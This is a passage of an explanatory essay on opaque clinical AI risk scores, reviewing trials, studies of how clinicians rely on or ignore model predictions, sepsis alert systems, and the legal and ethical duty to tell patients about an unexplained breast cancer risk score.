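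A trial by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, tested a network that read hospital patients' ECGs and estimated their risk of death from any cause. The trial randomized 15,965 patients, under the care of 39 physicians, to determine whether the physician would receive the network's report and a warning if the risk was high. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference of about 7 deaths per 1,000 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose risk of death was 31% lower with the alert (hazard ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90).

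The benefit was concentrated among the patients the alert flagged, as one would expect if the alert caused it. The same physicians treated patients in both groups. If the warnings made them more watchful in general, the control patients would have benefited too, and the trial would have understated the effect.

This trial is the best evidence so far that acting on an unexplained score can save lives. Its warning was about death from any cause, so it explained even less than the invented patient's score, which at least names a disease. But the patients were already in a hospital, where doctors could examine them, repeat tests and watch them closely within hours, which isn't true of a healthy woman at home with a five-year risk. The trial also tested the warning together with everything physicians did in response, so it can't show which of their actions helped.

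### An invitation that made little difference

Hill and colleagues ran a trial covering 23,745 people in six primary care practices in England. A machine-learning model identified people at high risk of atrial fibrillation. The practices invited the high-risk people in one group for tests, while high-risk people in the other group had routine care. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm disorder in 5.63% of the first group and 4.93% of the second. The trial showed no clear benefit, since the odds ratio of 1.15 had a confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.73, which is compatible with both a useful increase in diagnoses and no increase.

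Among the people who had the tests, the rate was 9.41%, and the odds of a diagnosis were more than twice as high as under routine care. But people chose whether to attend, so this difference does not prove that the model works when people cooperate. Those who had noticed a fluttering heartbeat may have been more likely to come. The result for everyone invited is fairer, and it reflects the fact that many people ignore invitations, as they would at any clinic. In ScreenTrustMRI, too, most of the women invited never joined the trial. If the same happened in a national program, the benefit for the whole population would be much smaller than the benefit for the participants.

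### Scores that lead to fewer tests

Doctors can also use a risk score to skip or delay a test. The WISDOM trial, whose main results appeared in *JAMA* in December 2025, randomized about 28,000 American women aged 40 to 74 either to yearly mammograms or to a schedule based on their risk. On the risk-based schedule, the researchers advised women at the highest risk to alternate between a mammogram and an MRI every six months. Most women on this schedule had a mammogram every two years, and low-risk women in their forties could wait. Cancers of stage IIB or worse were no more common with the risk-based schedule, but it did not reduce biopsies.

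WISDOM estimated risk from a questionnaire, breast density and genetic tests. Its formula is complicated, but a doctor can see that a woman is in the highest-risk group because of, say, a harmful BRCA1 variant, and can have the genetic test repeated to make sure. Being able to check the reasons for a score matters more for women who are told to wait because their score is low. An extra scan prompted by a wrong high score will probably find nothing, but a woman with a wrong low score is not scanned and learns of the mistake when she finds a lump. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was dangerous for the same reason.

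A trial can also protect against this kind of error if it follows the people with low scores. According to Lund University, the Swedish MASAI trial used AI scores to decide whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. Women with low scores therefore lost a second reading they would otherwise have had. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports 12% fewer cancers between screenings with AI than with two radiologists, and no more false positives. MASAI used AI to find existing cancers, not to predict future ones, so it does not show that a woman with a low five-year score can safely skip a mammogram.

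### When a test can catch the mistake

In ScreenTrustMRI, a high AI score led to an MRI, a suspicious area on the MRI led to a biopsy, and surgery or other treatment was supposed to follow only if a pathologist saw cancer cells. The pathologist could judge the tissue without knowing anything about the program. If the program wrongly gave a woman a high score, she had an unnecessary MRI and possibly an unnecessary biopsy.

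When a score leads straight to a drug or an operation, no scan comes first to catch an error. If a woman takes tamoxifen for five years and stays healthy, nobody will ever know whether the drug prevented a cancer or she was never going to get one, so all the evidence has to come from groups of other women. It is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before prescribing the drug than before ordering a scan, even if a doctor expects both to do the same amount of good.

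How well a follow-up test protects a patient from a wrong score depends on what the test measures. An echocardiogram shows whether the heart is weak now, which is what the network in Yao's trial predicted. A clear MRI shows no sign of cancer now, but it doesn't test the invented patient's five-year score. A biopsy can prove that a tumor is cancer, but not that it would ever have harmed her. Follow-up testing makes a wrong score less dangerous, but a trial still has to show that the testing does more good than harm.

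Trials have also tested the more demanding case, in which a score leads to treatment with nothing further to confirm the risk. In P-1, women received tamoxifen or a placebo after being identified as high-risk by criteria that included the Gail model, a public formula based on a few questions. Wijnberge and colleagues (2020) tested a machine-learning model that warned anesthesiologists during surgery when a patient's blood pressure was about to fall, and they treated the patient before it did. Patients in the warning group had less hypotension than the others. But the anesthesiologists could watch the pressure on a monitor and change course within minutes, while a woman taking a preventive drug for five years has no such monitor.

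The trial by Lin and colleagues falls between the two cases. Physicians could respond to the warning with a test, a treatment or closer observation, and many of those responses would have given them new information about the patient before they did anything irreversible.

The hypothetical patient's doctor can cite ScreenTrustMRI as a reason to discuss an MRI, while explaining that the women in the trial were more likely than the patient to have a hidden cancer. For tamoxifen, the doctor still has to assume that the P-1 results apply to the patient.

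## How clinicians use predictions they cannot check

A risk score affects a patient only if somebody acts on it. The doctor treating the invented patient could make the mistake of over-reliance, following the model when it is wrong and the doctor's own judgment would have been right, or could ignore the model when it is right. Researchers have looked for both mistakes, mostly by giving clinicians written cases with and without a prediction, and sometimes by watching them use a tool their hospital already uses.

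### Better estimates, same decisions

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, showed 51 American oncologists three invented cases of advanced lung cancer. For each case, the oncologists estimated how many months the patient had left to live. They also said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care, which aims to provide comfort and relieve symptoms, and whether they would discuss what treatment the patient would want near the end of life. They then saw the same case with one added sentence, a survival prediction from an algorithm that gave no reasons, and answered the questions again.

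An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of the figure from a prognostic index. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 75.8%, a gain of 20.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.9 to 27.9). But the oncologists changed only 0.7% of their answers about palliative care and 1.3% about end-of-life planning.

The gain shows that the oncologists were willing to adopt the number, but not that they could judge whether it was right. The algorithm was imaginary, and the researchers had built its predictions around the same index figures they used as the correct answers. An oncologist who copied a prediction in months would have scored perfectly.

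The wording of the prediction made a large difference. A prediction in months raised accuracy by 27.4 points. A statement that the patient's prognosis was good, intermediate or poor compared with the doctor's other patients raised it by only 2.0 points, which could be chance. The difference is partly because the question asked for months. But reports of image-based scores give a risk category along with the percentage, and a doctor who reads only "high risk" may not learn how high the risk is.

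The decisions may have stayed the same for several reasons. Guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients, whatever their prognosis, and most of the oncologists had already chosen them. The main exception was the patient with the best prognosis, whom only 43.1% would have referred to palliative care at first. An accurate prediction that she would live for about three years gave the other oncologists no new reason to refer her. Parikh and colleagues also suggest that the oncologists may have stuck to the answers they had just given, or that the prediction seldom shifted their estimate of a patient's survival past the point at which they would act.

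The last explanation matters for prevention, where guidelines set explicit risk thresholds for action. A score that moves a woman from 2.4% to 3.4% makes no difference to a doctor who would offer an MRI at 1.7%. But nothing else about the invented patient suggests a high risk, so her score does take her past the threshold. Parikh and colleagues also note that risk estimates changed whom doctors referred in earlier experiments on cancer screening. Their own result is therefore weak evidence that her doctor would ignore the score.

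### Following a biased model

The predictions in that experiment were always right. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a model is wrong, and whether an explanation helps clinicians notice. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to review descriptions, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients whose lungs had suddenly begun to fail. The clinicians then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

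Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' university, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted features unrelated to the illness, such as low bone density.

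Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far each kind of help moved that figure.

| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy much more than the standard model improved it. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. Jabbour told the same outlet that the team had made the heat maps obviously wrong and was surprised that clinicians did not notice.

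The heat maps may still have helped a little. With a biased model, clinicians who saw them did 2.3 points better than clinicians who did not, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The maps could have undone more than half of the damage or none of it. They were also hard to interpret, because a clinician who saw a colored patch over a bone had to realize that the model was using the bone as a sign of age and that age was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

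The disease was already present, so these clinicians could check the model's output against an X-ray and blood tests. The hypothetical patient's doctor would have much less evidence for questioning a biased score.

Explanations also seem to add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the second gain was small enough to be chance. The experiment was one of only eight studies, about 16% of those covered, that the reviewers rated as having a low risk of bias.

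### Influence on drug doses

Unlike diagnoses, many treatment decisions have no known best answer. For example, doctors treat sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, with fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, but they disagree widely about how much of each to give. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied this decision.

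In the experiment, 86 intensive care doctors each used a computer to choose doses for 16 patients. For some patients they had no advice. For others they saw the doses other doctors had prescribed, the doses recommended by an AI system, or the AI's doses with a simple explanation that ranked the patient's measurements by importance. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each.

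The AI's recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 milliliters an hour compared with no advice. Adding an explanation did not make the recommendation more persuasive, with a shift of 85 milliliters an hour. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted the dose by 70 milliliters an hour, which was not statistically significant. The pattern for the other drug was similar.

The experiment measured how much the AI influenced doctors, but it could not show whether that influence was good for patients because there was no agreed correct dose. It does show that doctors may act on advice they cannot check, which the oncologists mostly did not do. The kind of decision may explain part of the difference. A doctor can move a dose slightly toward the AI's figure, but whether to refer a patient or order an MRI is a yes-or-no decision.

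Some of the doctors complained that the measurements named in the explanations made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues argue that an AI system is valuable partly because it can find patterns that doctors don't see, but an explanation built from such patterns is unlikely to convince a doctor. Explaining a mammogram score would pose the same problem if the score depended on a texture radiologists have no name for.

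### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

Average results can hide large differences between people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Each judged 65 images in three rounds, at least a day apart. In the first round they worked alone, in the second they saw a model's estimate, and in the third they also saw an explanation. The explanation showed which parts of the image resembled parts of earlier images of fetuses whose age was known.

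The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw its explanation, though the second improvement could be chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done better by copying it. They also had good reason to defer to it, because sonographers normally measure the head and are not trained to judge age by eye.

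The table shows five of the ten clinicians. "Agreement" is how often a clinician's estimate fell within the model's range, which was usually about two weeks wide.

| Clinician | Agreement, estimate only | Agreement, with explanation | Change in average error after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 98% | 7.1 days smaller |
| B | 29% | 37% | 7.1 days smaller |
| C | 100% | 100% | 1.1 days smaller |
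| D | 100% | 100% | 0.4 days larger |
| E | 97% | 69% | 4.4 days larger |

Clinician A wrote that the explanations improved trust and understanding. Clinician E wrote that they "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. Clinician D did not need them and felt that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was enough explanation. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as a clinician's age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit, though with ten people only a very strong pattern would have been detectable.

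Nicolson and colleagues also measured both kinds of mistake. For each image, they compared the clinician's unaided answer with the model's estimate. If the model's estimate was closer to the true age, the clinician should have moved toward it, and if it was further away, the clinician should have kept their original answer. Clinicians met this standard for 66% of the images when they saw only the estimate and for 69% when they also saw the explanation. In the last round, they ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

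The clinicians in Jabbour's study made the opposite mistake of following bad advice, but half of the AI predictions they saw came from biased models. Which mistake is more common depends heavily on the model's accuracy. An accurate model rarely gives bad advice, so clinicians who use one have far more chances to err by ignoring good advice.

### What clinicians say and what they do

Clinicians generally say they want explanations. In Brown, Oguss and colleagues' *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), 39 hospital nurses and physicians compared three kinds of explanation for a model that predicted whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The first showed how much each measurement contributed to the risk, as Shapley values do. The second showed how the measurements would have to change for the patient to drop out of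 the high-risk group. The third gave a rule that was enough to keep the patient in that group, such as a heart rate above 92 combined with a breathing rate above 20.

The participants rated each kind of explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. On average, they agreed mildly that the explanations increased their trust in the model's predictions, with mean scores of 0.54 for contributions, 0.37 for changes and 0.30 for rules. Contributions also scored highest for understanding. Nearly half wanted to see more than one kind together, and most preferred a short list to a complete one.

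Brown and colleagues included one measure of behavior. Before and after each explanation, participants ranked the five measurements they thought best showed the patient was in danger. The rankings changed by an average of 0.81 places after participants saw contributions, 0.68 after rules and 0.54 after changes. The explanations therefore had some effect on how clinicians thought about a patient. But all five patients were made-up cases chosen to look high-risk, and the model rated them all as high-risk. Clinicians most need an explanation when the model is wrong, but the experiment could not show whether an explanation would then make them trust the model less.

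People's stated trust in a system does not always match how well they think they understand it. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026), 68 clinicians in Germany each read one of three stories about an AI recommendation, set in an emergency department, intensive care or cancer treatment. Those who read the emergency department story rated the AI as less explainable than the other two groups did, but the groups' ratings of its trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

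Clinicians' stated opinions are also an uncertain guide to their behavior. The intensive care doctors in Nagendran's experiment rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average, but neither their ratings nor their general attitudes to AI were related to how closely they followed the explained advice. In the ultrasound experiment, the clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, but they gave that opinion after the last round, and there were only ten of them.

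The same clinicians became less willing to use AI even as it made them more accurate. Before the experiment, their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such algorithms in their own practice was 4.3 out of 5. Afterwards it was 3.5, although their errors had shrunk by more than a third. They had also become more confident in their own estimates. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors use a risk score well therefore has to look at their decisions as well as survey their opinions.

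### Radiologists at work

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital made decisions with AI. They observed them for more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019. The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool, and formed their own opinion before clicking to see the tool's. In all three departments the two opinions usually differed, and the tool never gave a reason.

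The chest radiologists, who were looking for lung cancer on CT scans, took their disagreements with the tool seriously. When it circled a spot they had not marked, they enlarged the spot, scrolled through the neighboring slices, changed the contrast and compared it with older scans. One radiologist checked three such spots, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another put a case aside when the tool was down, then reluctantly wrote the report without it.

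The breast radiologists' tool could hardly change their decisions in either direction. They mostly dismissed what it marked. Each evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case, and the tool kept marking spots they had already judged harmless. "I blow so many things off," one said. They also ignored the tool when it didn't mark something that worried them. Another radiologist explained that a clean result could not justify canceling a biopsy.

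In the third department, radiologists compared X-rays of children's hands with a textbook to judge how mature the bones were. The tool's assessment differed from theirs in about two-thirds of cases, and they could not tell which was wrong. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the radiologists in the breast and bone departments either ignored their tools or accepted the results without much thought.

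Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to the chest radiologists' habit of investigating the AI's results. The task probably made that habit easier to keep up. A CT scan gives a radiologist plenty to investigate, since it consists of many thin slices that can be viewed in different ways. Chest radiologists most feared overlooking a spot, and the tool marked spots for them. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether a spot was cancer, and the tool only showed them where to look.

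The breast radiologists may not have been wrong. One radiologist called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged it benign. The tool may have been right from the start, but confirming that would have required following the patient for years. The department had no such follow-up, so its radiologists could not learn which of the tool's results they should have believed.

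These tools at least marked a place that a person could inspect, which the invented patient's score does not.

### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals have longer experience with models that warn of sepsis. TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, combines a patient's history with current measurements and alerts staff when the risk is high. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 physicians and nurses who had used TREWS for months. None fully understood how it worked, and some wrongly believed it checked each measurement against a fixed limit. They did not think knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions.

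Over two years at five hospitals, the sepsis alert system TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded an assessment of 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the cases they assessed. Clinicians will evidently respond to an opaque system even when most of its alerts turn out not to be sepsis, provided that checking an alert is quick and missing a case is dangerous.

By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from another widely used system, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers restricted it to data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. It had learned to recognize patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. Alerts about these patients are of little use, so ignoring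 them was partly a reasonable response to a poor tool. The article also attributes the low acknowledgment rate to alert fatigue and workload, and it cautions that TREWS and the Epic model differ in too many ways to credit TREWS's success to a single cause.

Duke University's hospital put nurses between its deep learning system, Sepsis Watch, and the emergency physician. The system sorts patients into color-coded risk categories. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with staff to describe how nurses monitor the output and pass their own assessment to the physician, who therefore hears a colleague's judgment as well as a score. The team that introduced the system reports in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that it had to invest heavily in building trust,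 defining responsibilities, and training staff.

### What clinicians use in place of reasons

The clinicians who worked with TREWS relied above all on their own examination, going to the bedside to check whether the patient looked ill. Seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care described the same approach in interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed them a prototype that warns of a patient's decline up to eight hours ahead. Two explanation methods sometimes gave different factors as the main reason for the same alert.

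The disagreement did not trouble the participants much as long as the alert was right. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and weigh the explanation against everything else they knew. Six said they cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. But the researchers had chosen only cases with correct predictions. The interviews don't show whether a clinician who saw two conflicting explanations for a false alarm would take them as a warning.

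A tool's track record was next in importance. Eleven of the 14 said their trust would depend on using the tool repeatedly and seeing how its predictions turned out. The staff who used TREWS had learned in this way which kinds of patients it handled well. But a good record with most patients can hide failures in a small group.

Some clinicians also trusted TREWS enough to use it because a colleague or the head of their department recommended it, or because they had read how its developers tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the people in the validation study resembled the patients in their own department. The same question applies to the invented patient's score, and the answer is discouraging because that score's validation study did not show acceptable calibration in women under 50.

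Finally, *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of interviews and surveys, found that clinicians valued predictions that came with a specific intervention. One of the Australian doctors would trust the prototype to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. The intensive care doctors in Nagendran's experiment did change their doses in response to an AI's recommendations. These were different doctors, but a limit set in an interview may not hold when a recommended dose is on the screen.

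These substitutes may matter more as clinicians get used to a tool. In interviews before one US health system introduced a sepsis alert, clinicians said they wanted to learn how the model worked and which factors went into its predictions (*Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*). After months of experience, the TREWS users no longer thought that such knowledge would affect what they did. Rahman and colleagues believe that explanations mainly help people begin to trust a tool, and that trust later rests on experience. That is plausible, but each set of interviews took place at a single point in time. Testing the idea would require following the same clinicians from their first alert onward.

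### Invented cases and older models

Most of the experiments used written cases on a screen. They may exaggerate over-reliance, because a wrong answer harmed nobody and participants could not examine the patient or order another test, the checks clinicians say they rely on most. They may also understate it, because a tired doctor with a full waiting room has less time to question a prediction than a volunteer filling in a survey. Jabbour's participants were also younger than the average clinician, and it is unclear whether older ones would have resisted the biased models better.

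The studies of real hospitals avoid these problems but cover few places. The TREWS interviews come from a single hospital where staff had accepted the system unusually well. None of the 14 Australians had used an AI-driven tool for such decisions, so they were guessing how they would behave.

Some of the technology studied is also old, since the radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues watched were using the tools of 2019. Newer language models can give reasons in sentences, and researchers have begun to test whether this helps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 physicians to work alone or with a language model's advice in one of three formats, including one that set out the reasoning step by step. These results may not apply to image-based scores that give only a percentage, because physicians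 can dispute a written reason, even one that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

The largest gap concerns prevention, since no doctor in these experiments was asked to decide whether to offer an intervention to a healthy person. Genetics provides some indirect evidence. Many surgeons told researchers that they managed patients with an uncertain BRCA variant as if it were harmful, so they were over-relying on a result that the laboratory had reported as uncertain. A risk score of 3.4% looks more definite than such a result, so doctors may over-rely on it too.

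### Why prevention is harder

TREWS could have warned doctors earlier, but after hearing from clinicians, its developers had it wait for a sign that an organ was failing, so that a doctor who came to the bedside would find something wrong. Henry and colleagues think this helped staff accept the system, and that doctors may reject a prediction that comes too early for them to verify. A preventive score always comes too early to verify. The invented patient's doctor, for example, could confirm the 3.4% only by waiting for a tumor to appear.

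When the interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before a patient had symptoms, the TREWS clinicians suggested evidence from a trial, or having dismissed an alert and later seen the patient diagnosed with sepsis. Hospital clinicians can have that experience within days. A doctor who dismisses a five-year risk score may wait years to see whether the patient becomes ill, and by then the patient may have moved away or the company may have replaced the model.

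Even a doctor who waits to see what happens will learn little from one patient. Nicolson and colleagues could tell whether a clinician had relied on the model too much because they knew the true age of every fetus. There is no such answer for the invented patient. The 3.4% estimate may have been right whether she develops cancer or stays healthy, so her outcome cannot show that her doctor was wrong to believe the score or wrong to ignore it.

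Seeing more patients only slowly improves a doctor's ability to check a score. Suppose a doctor follows 100 women for five years, all with a score of 3.4%. About three will develop cancer if the score is right, and about two if it is double the true risk. A doctor who accepted the score only if at least three women developed cancer would wrongly reject a correct score about a third of the time and wrongly accept a doubled one about a quarter of the time. The doctor would need more than 500 such women to tell the two possibilities apart with reasonable confidence. By contrast, a doctor who has checked 100 sepsis alerts knows how often they are right to within about 10 percentage points.

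The feedback that does arrive tends to support whatever the doctor already does. If a doctor ignores the score in 100 women, about 97 will have no cancer five years later, and ignoring it will seem sensible. If the doctor instead gives all 100 tamoxifen, slightly more than 97 will be free of cancer, and the drug will seem to have worked in nearly everyone. With MRI, false alarms come within weeks, while any benefit from an earlier diagnosis takes years to appear and is hard to recognize in one woman. Doctors who judge by experience may therefore turn against MRI before they could see it help anyone.

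The other substitutes for a reason are weaker here too. Neither a normal breast examination nor a clear MRI would test her five-year score. Colleagues can recommend the score, but they have had no more feedback on it than her doctor has. The guideline does advise doctors to consider an MRI, which makes the score easier to use but no easier to check.

A large clinic or a cancer registry could collect the feedback that a single doctor cannot. It would have to record each woman's score, the model version, any extra scans or drugs she had because of the score, and whether she developed cancer. After five years, it could tell doctors how many of their own patients with scores near 3.4% had developed cancer, with separate figures for women under 50. Until then, the invented patient's doctor has to rely on results from other doctors' patients in the validation study.

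## What a patient must be told for consent to be valid

The hypothetical patient's doctor can't check her 3.4% risk estimate, but has to tell her something about it before she agrees to an MRI or a drug. Ethicists usually break valid consent into five parts: the patient must be capable of deciding, the doctor must disclose the relevant facts, and the patient must understand them, choose freely, and actually agree. An opaque score mainly complicates disclosure and understanding, because the patient will probably ask why her risk is high and nobody knows.

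### The reasonable doctor and the reasonable patient

US courts began to hold doctors liable for withholding information around 1960. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that states are now about evenly divided between two standards of disclosure. Under the older standard, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances. The newer one comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case about a young man whose surgeon had not warned him that an operation for back pain might paralyze him. The court held that the duty to disclose depends on what the patient needs to know rather than on medical custom. A doctor must disclose any "material" risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding whether to go ahead.

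The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar standard in 2015, in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board*. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9% to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, because serious harm to the baby was unlikely and she thought most women who knew of the risk would ask for a cesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy. The court held that the obstetrician should have warned Montgomery and discussed a cesarean with her. It also held that a risk is material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it, and that the probability alone doesn't determine whether a risk is material.

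The reasonable-doctor standard gives little guidance on image-based scores, because clinics started using Clairity's score only in February 2026 and doctors have no settled custom yet. The reasonable-patient standard is easier to apply, since many women of 45 would want to know that the score has not shown acceptable calibration in women under 50. *Montgomery* can require more for a particular patient. If the invented patient's mother had died of a blood clot, her doctor ought to discuss tamoxifen's clot risk at length, even if most women her age would give it little thought.

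A doctor can satisfy the law and still leave a patient poorly informed. Cohen explains that a patient who sues must show that the doctor failed to disclose a specific risk, that this risk came about, and that she or a prudent person in her position would have decided differently had they known of it. Suppose the invented patient takes tamoxifen because of her score and develops a clot. If her doctor warned her about clots but not about the weak evidence for women her age, she will struggle to show that an undisclosed risk came about, because nobody can establish that 3.4% was too high for her. Some states also limit the duty to surgery and other invasive procedures, so it may not cover a prescription.

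### Agreeing to the score and agreeing to what follows

Computing the score and acting on it are separate decisions. The software uses existing images, so computing the score carries no physical risk, and doctors don't normally ask permission to run another analysis on an image. But the patient can't unlearn the result, and once it is in her record, her doctor has to decide what to do about it.

Whether the clinic should ask her first depends on the kind of choice. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) separates choices that depend on a patient's own values from features of a clinic that affect everyone. A patient can choose whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before a therapy appointment, but neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out of a sepsis alert built into the hospital's record system. The hospital has to justify the alert with evidence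 that it is safe, effective and fair, and a patient's signed consent can't replace that evidence.

A woman who pays for an image-based score has chosen it, but a clinic could also run the software on every mammogram, much as a hospital runs its sepsis alert. The clinic would still have a good reason to ask for consent. Almost everyone with sepsis wants treatment within hours, whereas women with the same five-year risk can reasonably want different things, including no further tests. A line in the forms that patients sign on arrival would be a poor way to ask. Spector-Bagdady and London point out that patients rarely read or understand these forms, and that their only alternative to signing is to go without care at that clinic.

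Before computing the score, the doctor should tell the patient what a high result could lead to. A woman who would refuse both extra scans and drugs has little to gain from the score. Agreeing to the score doesn't commit a patient to an MRI. To decide whether to have one, she needs different information, mainly about false alarms, biopsies and overdiagnosis.

### Whether US law requires a doctor to mention AI

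Cohen concludes that in most cases a doctor can legally use AI to reach a recommendation without telling the patient. He had no rulings on the point, so he reasoned by analogy. A recommendation may draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the doctor's last 30 patients, and nobody expects the doctor to list them all. If an AI prediction is another input of this kind, the doctor need not mention it either.

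Other analogies favor disclosure, but Cohen finds them weaker. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a patient could sue when two of his chosen surgeon's colleagues operated instead. An AI system would be a little like the substitute surgeons if it made the decision in the doctor's place, but not if it only advised the doctor. In *Moore v. Regents*, the California Supreme Court held that a doctor should have told a patient about his plan to develop a cell line from the patient's tissue, because an outside interest might affect the doctor's judgment. That comparison is closer when a hospital buys AI to save money than when the AI is meant to improve care.

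Cohen also considers whether opacity matters. A patient would certainly want to know if her doctor had chosen a treatment by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy. The doctor can't explain how the toy gets its answers and may not be able to explain how aspirin works, but has good evidence for aspirin. Cohen thinks regulatory review or trial data could provide similar grounds for trusting an opaque model. He thinks the ethical case for disclosure is strongest when a doctor lacks such grounds, or when hospital policy or an insurer's rules make it hard to disregard the model. A doctor who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks might also be liable.

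This is still roughly how the law stands. The law professor Sara Gerke said in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there is little case law and that the doctrine of informed consent does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases.

The invented patient's case is closer to Cohen's exceptions than to his general rule. Her score is the only evidence that she is at high risk, rather than one input among many. The FDA's authorization gives her doctor grounds for trusting the score in women generally, but much weaker grounds for trusting it in women her age. Cohen discusses a similar example, a mammogram model trained on too few Black women. He suggests that doctors might tell patients in an underrepresented group that the model may be less accurate for them and ask for their consent, as they would before offering a drug tested on a different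 kind of cancer.

Her doctor could hardly conceal the score anyway, since it is the only reason to offer her an MRI. Patients are less likely to be told about a low score. If a clinic scores every mammogram, a woman with a score of 0.9% may be offered ordinary screening and never learn that a model helped decide it.

### The case for a general duty and Hatherley's reply

Some ethicists argue that doctors should disclose the risks created by black-box models, just as they disclose a drug's side effects. Whether a risk calls for disclosure depends on how severe and how likely the harm is. The risks these ethicists mention include attackers altering an image to cause a wrong output, bias from unrepresentative training data, and a mismatch between the model's hidden assumptions and the patient's circumstances. An example of such a mismatch is the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as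 low-risk, a rating that held only if they got intensive care.

One objection to disclosing a mismatch is that it only means the risk estimate may be wrong, and doctors don't normally warn patients that the research behind their advice may be flawed. Supporters of disclosure reply that a personalized estimate seems more trustworthy than a general statistic, so a doctor who presents an estimate as personal should also explain how it can be wrong.

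Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects a general duty to disclose. He argues that a doctor who says nothing does no wrong, though he doesn't deny that telling patients might sometimes be better. He considers software that supports a doctor's decision and doesn't change after its release, which describes most medical AI on the market.

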